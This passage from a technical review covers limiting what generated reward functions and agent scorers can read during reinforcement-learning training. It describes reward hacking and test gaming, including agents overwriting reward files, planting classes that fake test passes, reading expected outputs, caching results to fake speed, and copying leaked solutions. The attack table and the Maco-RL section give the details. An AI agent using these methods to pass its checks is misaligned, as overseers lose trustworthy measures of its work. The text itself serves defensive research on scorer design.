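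One published reward function takes the object's rotation, the goal rotation, the object's angular velocity, the object's position and the fingertips' positions. Its improved version gives up to 0.5 per step for turning the object towards the goal and up to 0.3 for keeping a fingertip close to the object, whichever way the object faces. With a declared list of reads, someone would have had to decide whether the fingertip term was acceptable.

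*Eureka* relies on the task's measure of success instead. This is a strong check because it tests the behaviour a reward produces, and it would reject a gripper that only taps. But it would miss the problem with a policy that taps three times and then delivers the cube, which succeeds at the task while earning 98 of its 98.5 points from the bonus. It also takes a lot of compute, since five searches of five rounds with 16 candidates each require 400 training runs per task. Checking the reads of all 400 functions would take 20 seconds at the speed of the steel audit.

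Later systems mostly check whether the code works before training starts:

- *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs each function and tests the shape and type of its output. If a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
- *Text2Touch* (2025) gives the model a signature with the name and type of every available variable, of which there are over 70. This greatly reduced code failures and led to better policies, but the list includes everything the model could use, so it restricts nothing.
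- *CRAFT* (2025), which designs rewards for teams of robots, includes the instruction "Only use provided variables" in its prompt. The function takes `self`, so the signature doesn't enforce the instruction.
- *RF-Agent* and *MLREF* still use *Eureka*'s TorchScript format, so a script can read the variables from the signature.

The same gap affects code that monitors robots as they work. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, discusses two systems that generate such code. It reports that one tests whether its code runs, but neither compares the code with what the task requires.

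*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) controls what the reward code reads by showing the model that writes it only the state and action vectors that the policy receives. The true reward, the episode length and the physics are hidden. In one task, a robot arm must press a visible button to open a cover over a second button, whose coordinates stay masked until the cover has opened. A reward that read them earlier would work in the simulator but not on a real robot, where no sensor can detect the button through the cover.

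This removes reads of privileged variables but not of variables the agent can change. If the policy could observe a touch counter, the model could still write a reward for raising it. Triantafyllidis and colleagues distinguish restricting the reward from restricting its designer. A reward that has to run on a real robot may read only what the robot can measure, but its designer may know the whole task. They restrict the designer as well, to test whether a model can discover useful rewards by itself.

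*WATERFALL* also does without the task's measure of success and has a vision model compare recordings of the policies instead. The model picked the better of two policies in 169 of 180 comparisons. Ten of the eleven rewards that the system accepted as solving their tasks did so reliably across repeated training runs.

Rewards for language models that answer questions can have a much smaller read set. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a model write short checkers for fixed kinds of requirement, such as a word count or a required ending. Each checker needs only the answer's text and runs once on a test input before use. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running scoring code on many generated answers before training to find wrong answers that it accepts. That test would complement a read check, which can't catch such answers.

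No published system appears to check the variables a generated reward function reads against an approved list before training. With *Eureka*'s format, a script would only need to parse the function's signature to do this. A designer could also build *Text2Touch*'s long signature from the approved variables, so that the model never receives the others.

### Scorers that rebuild the agent's work

Scoring code for language-model agents often has to run programs that the agent wrote, so the scorer can't limit its input to a few numbers, but it can limit what those programs can read and write. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this for 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code.

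After each step, the scorer works on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container:

1. It rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any compiled files that the agent left.
2. It builds and runs the program under a restricted user account, which can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs.
3. It stops all of the agent's processes before it computes the reward.

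The step earns 0 if the build fails, grading takes too long, or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. This keeps the agent from passing by crashing the tests, which separate containers alone don't prevent.

Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own scorers and added a defence for each attack that worked. Some of the attacks show which flows the scorer had left open:

| Attack | Result before the fix | Defence |
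|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the reward file | The step passes | The score travels through a channel that the agent can't write |
| A planted class reports that every test passed | The step passes | The scorer's own test runner loads first |
| The submitted program opens the file of expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases pass | Only the administrator account can read the file |
| A cache returns stored results for repeated inputs | The code appears 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | The scorer changes the inputs before every timing |

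The cache resembles a declared touch counter. The scorer was supposed to measure running time, which the submitted code was supposed to affect, so a list of permitted reads would have allowed the flow. The researchers tested each new defence against both the attack and a correct solution, so that a stricter scorer would not reject honest work.

*Train What You Deploy* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement, in which the scorer copies its tests into the sandbox after the agent has finished, runs them and deletes them, so the agent never sees them. But the agent can change the sandbox before the tests run, so it might still leave behind a file that the test program loads, as in SWE-bench Verified. The system also checks all 14,601 of its environments before training, so that a broken one doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

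Agents can also read things that the designers forgot were there. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, in which it adds features to existing software. In an early run, the model copied solutions that had been left in the environment. It did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, which are the ones that training reinforces.

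The copies came from build folders, installed packages and download caches, and in a related set of tasks the model found fixes in the version history. The researchers deleted these sources, and isolated and restored the test files so the agent could not change the scoring. The published rates come from the run before the clean-up, so they don't show how well it worked. Deleting known leaks can also miss unnoticed ones. A safer method is to build each sandbox from a declared list of files and block the network so the agent can't download the solution. In 56 of the 69 *Multi-step SWE* projects, the agent's only network access is to the service that runs its model.

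### What the restrictions cost

Duplicating the state takes little memory for small values but a lot for images. If the reward reads a 128 × 128 colour image for each of 4,096 robots, the copies take about 200 MB per step. Copies also go out of date if a designer adds a physics step after the code that builds the snapshot.

The simulation may also run more slowly, because the simulator has to compute every declared field on every step. If the snapshot includes a ray sensor, the simulator casts the rays even when the reward term that uses them has a weight of zero. A program can avoid this by building the list of fields from the configuration, but the team then has to run the read check for each configuration. For agent scorers, the added time is build time. One attempt at all of *Multi-step SWE* has 574 steps, and each needs its own container and grading run.

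Rewards that depend on the past are harder to write with a read-only snapshot. For example, the feet-air-time term in LeggedGym-Ex can't update its timers in one. If the simulator keeps the timers, the reward stays simple, but the analysis has to cover the simulator code that updates them. Otherwise, the reward function can take the timers as input and return the updated values, as with immutable state.

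A short list of declared reads can also omit information the scorer needs. In *Maco-RL*, a language-model judge gave one attempt full marks although the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls in 144 turns. The researchers then required evidence from the tools' outputs, so an action the agent only claimed to have taken no longer counted.

Some restrictions make rewards less effective. Ma and colleagues compared *Eureka* with Language to Rewards, an earlier method in which a model can only combine reward terms that people have written, such as the distance between two objects. Language to Rewards did about as well on simple tasks but much worse on tasks for two robot hands. With a reward it assembled from six distance terms, pouring from a kettle succeeded 7% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much a read list alone would hurt performance, because Language to Rewards restricts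 the formula as well as the inputs. *WATERFALL* restricted only the inputs, and on tasks with hidden information it outperformed methods that received more information about the task.
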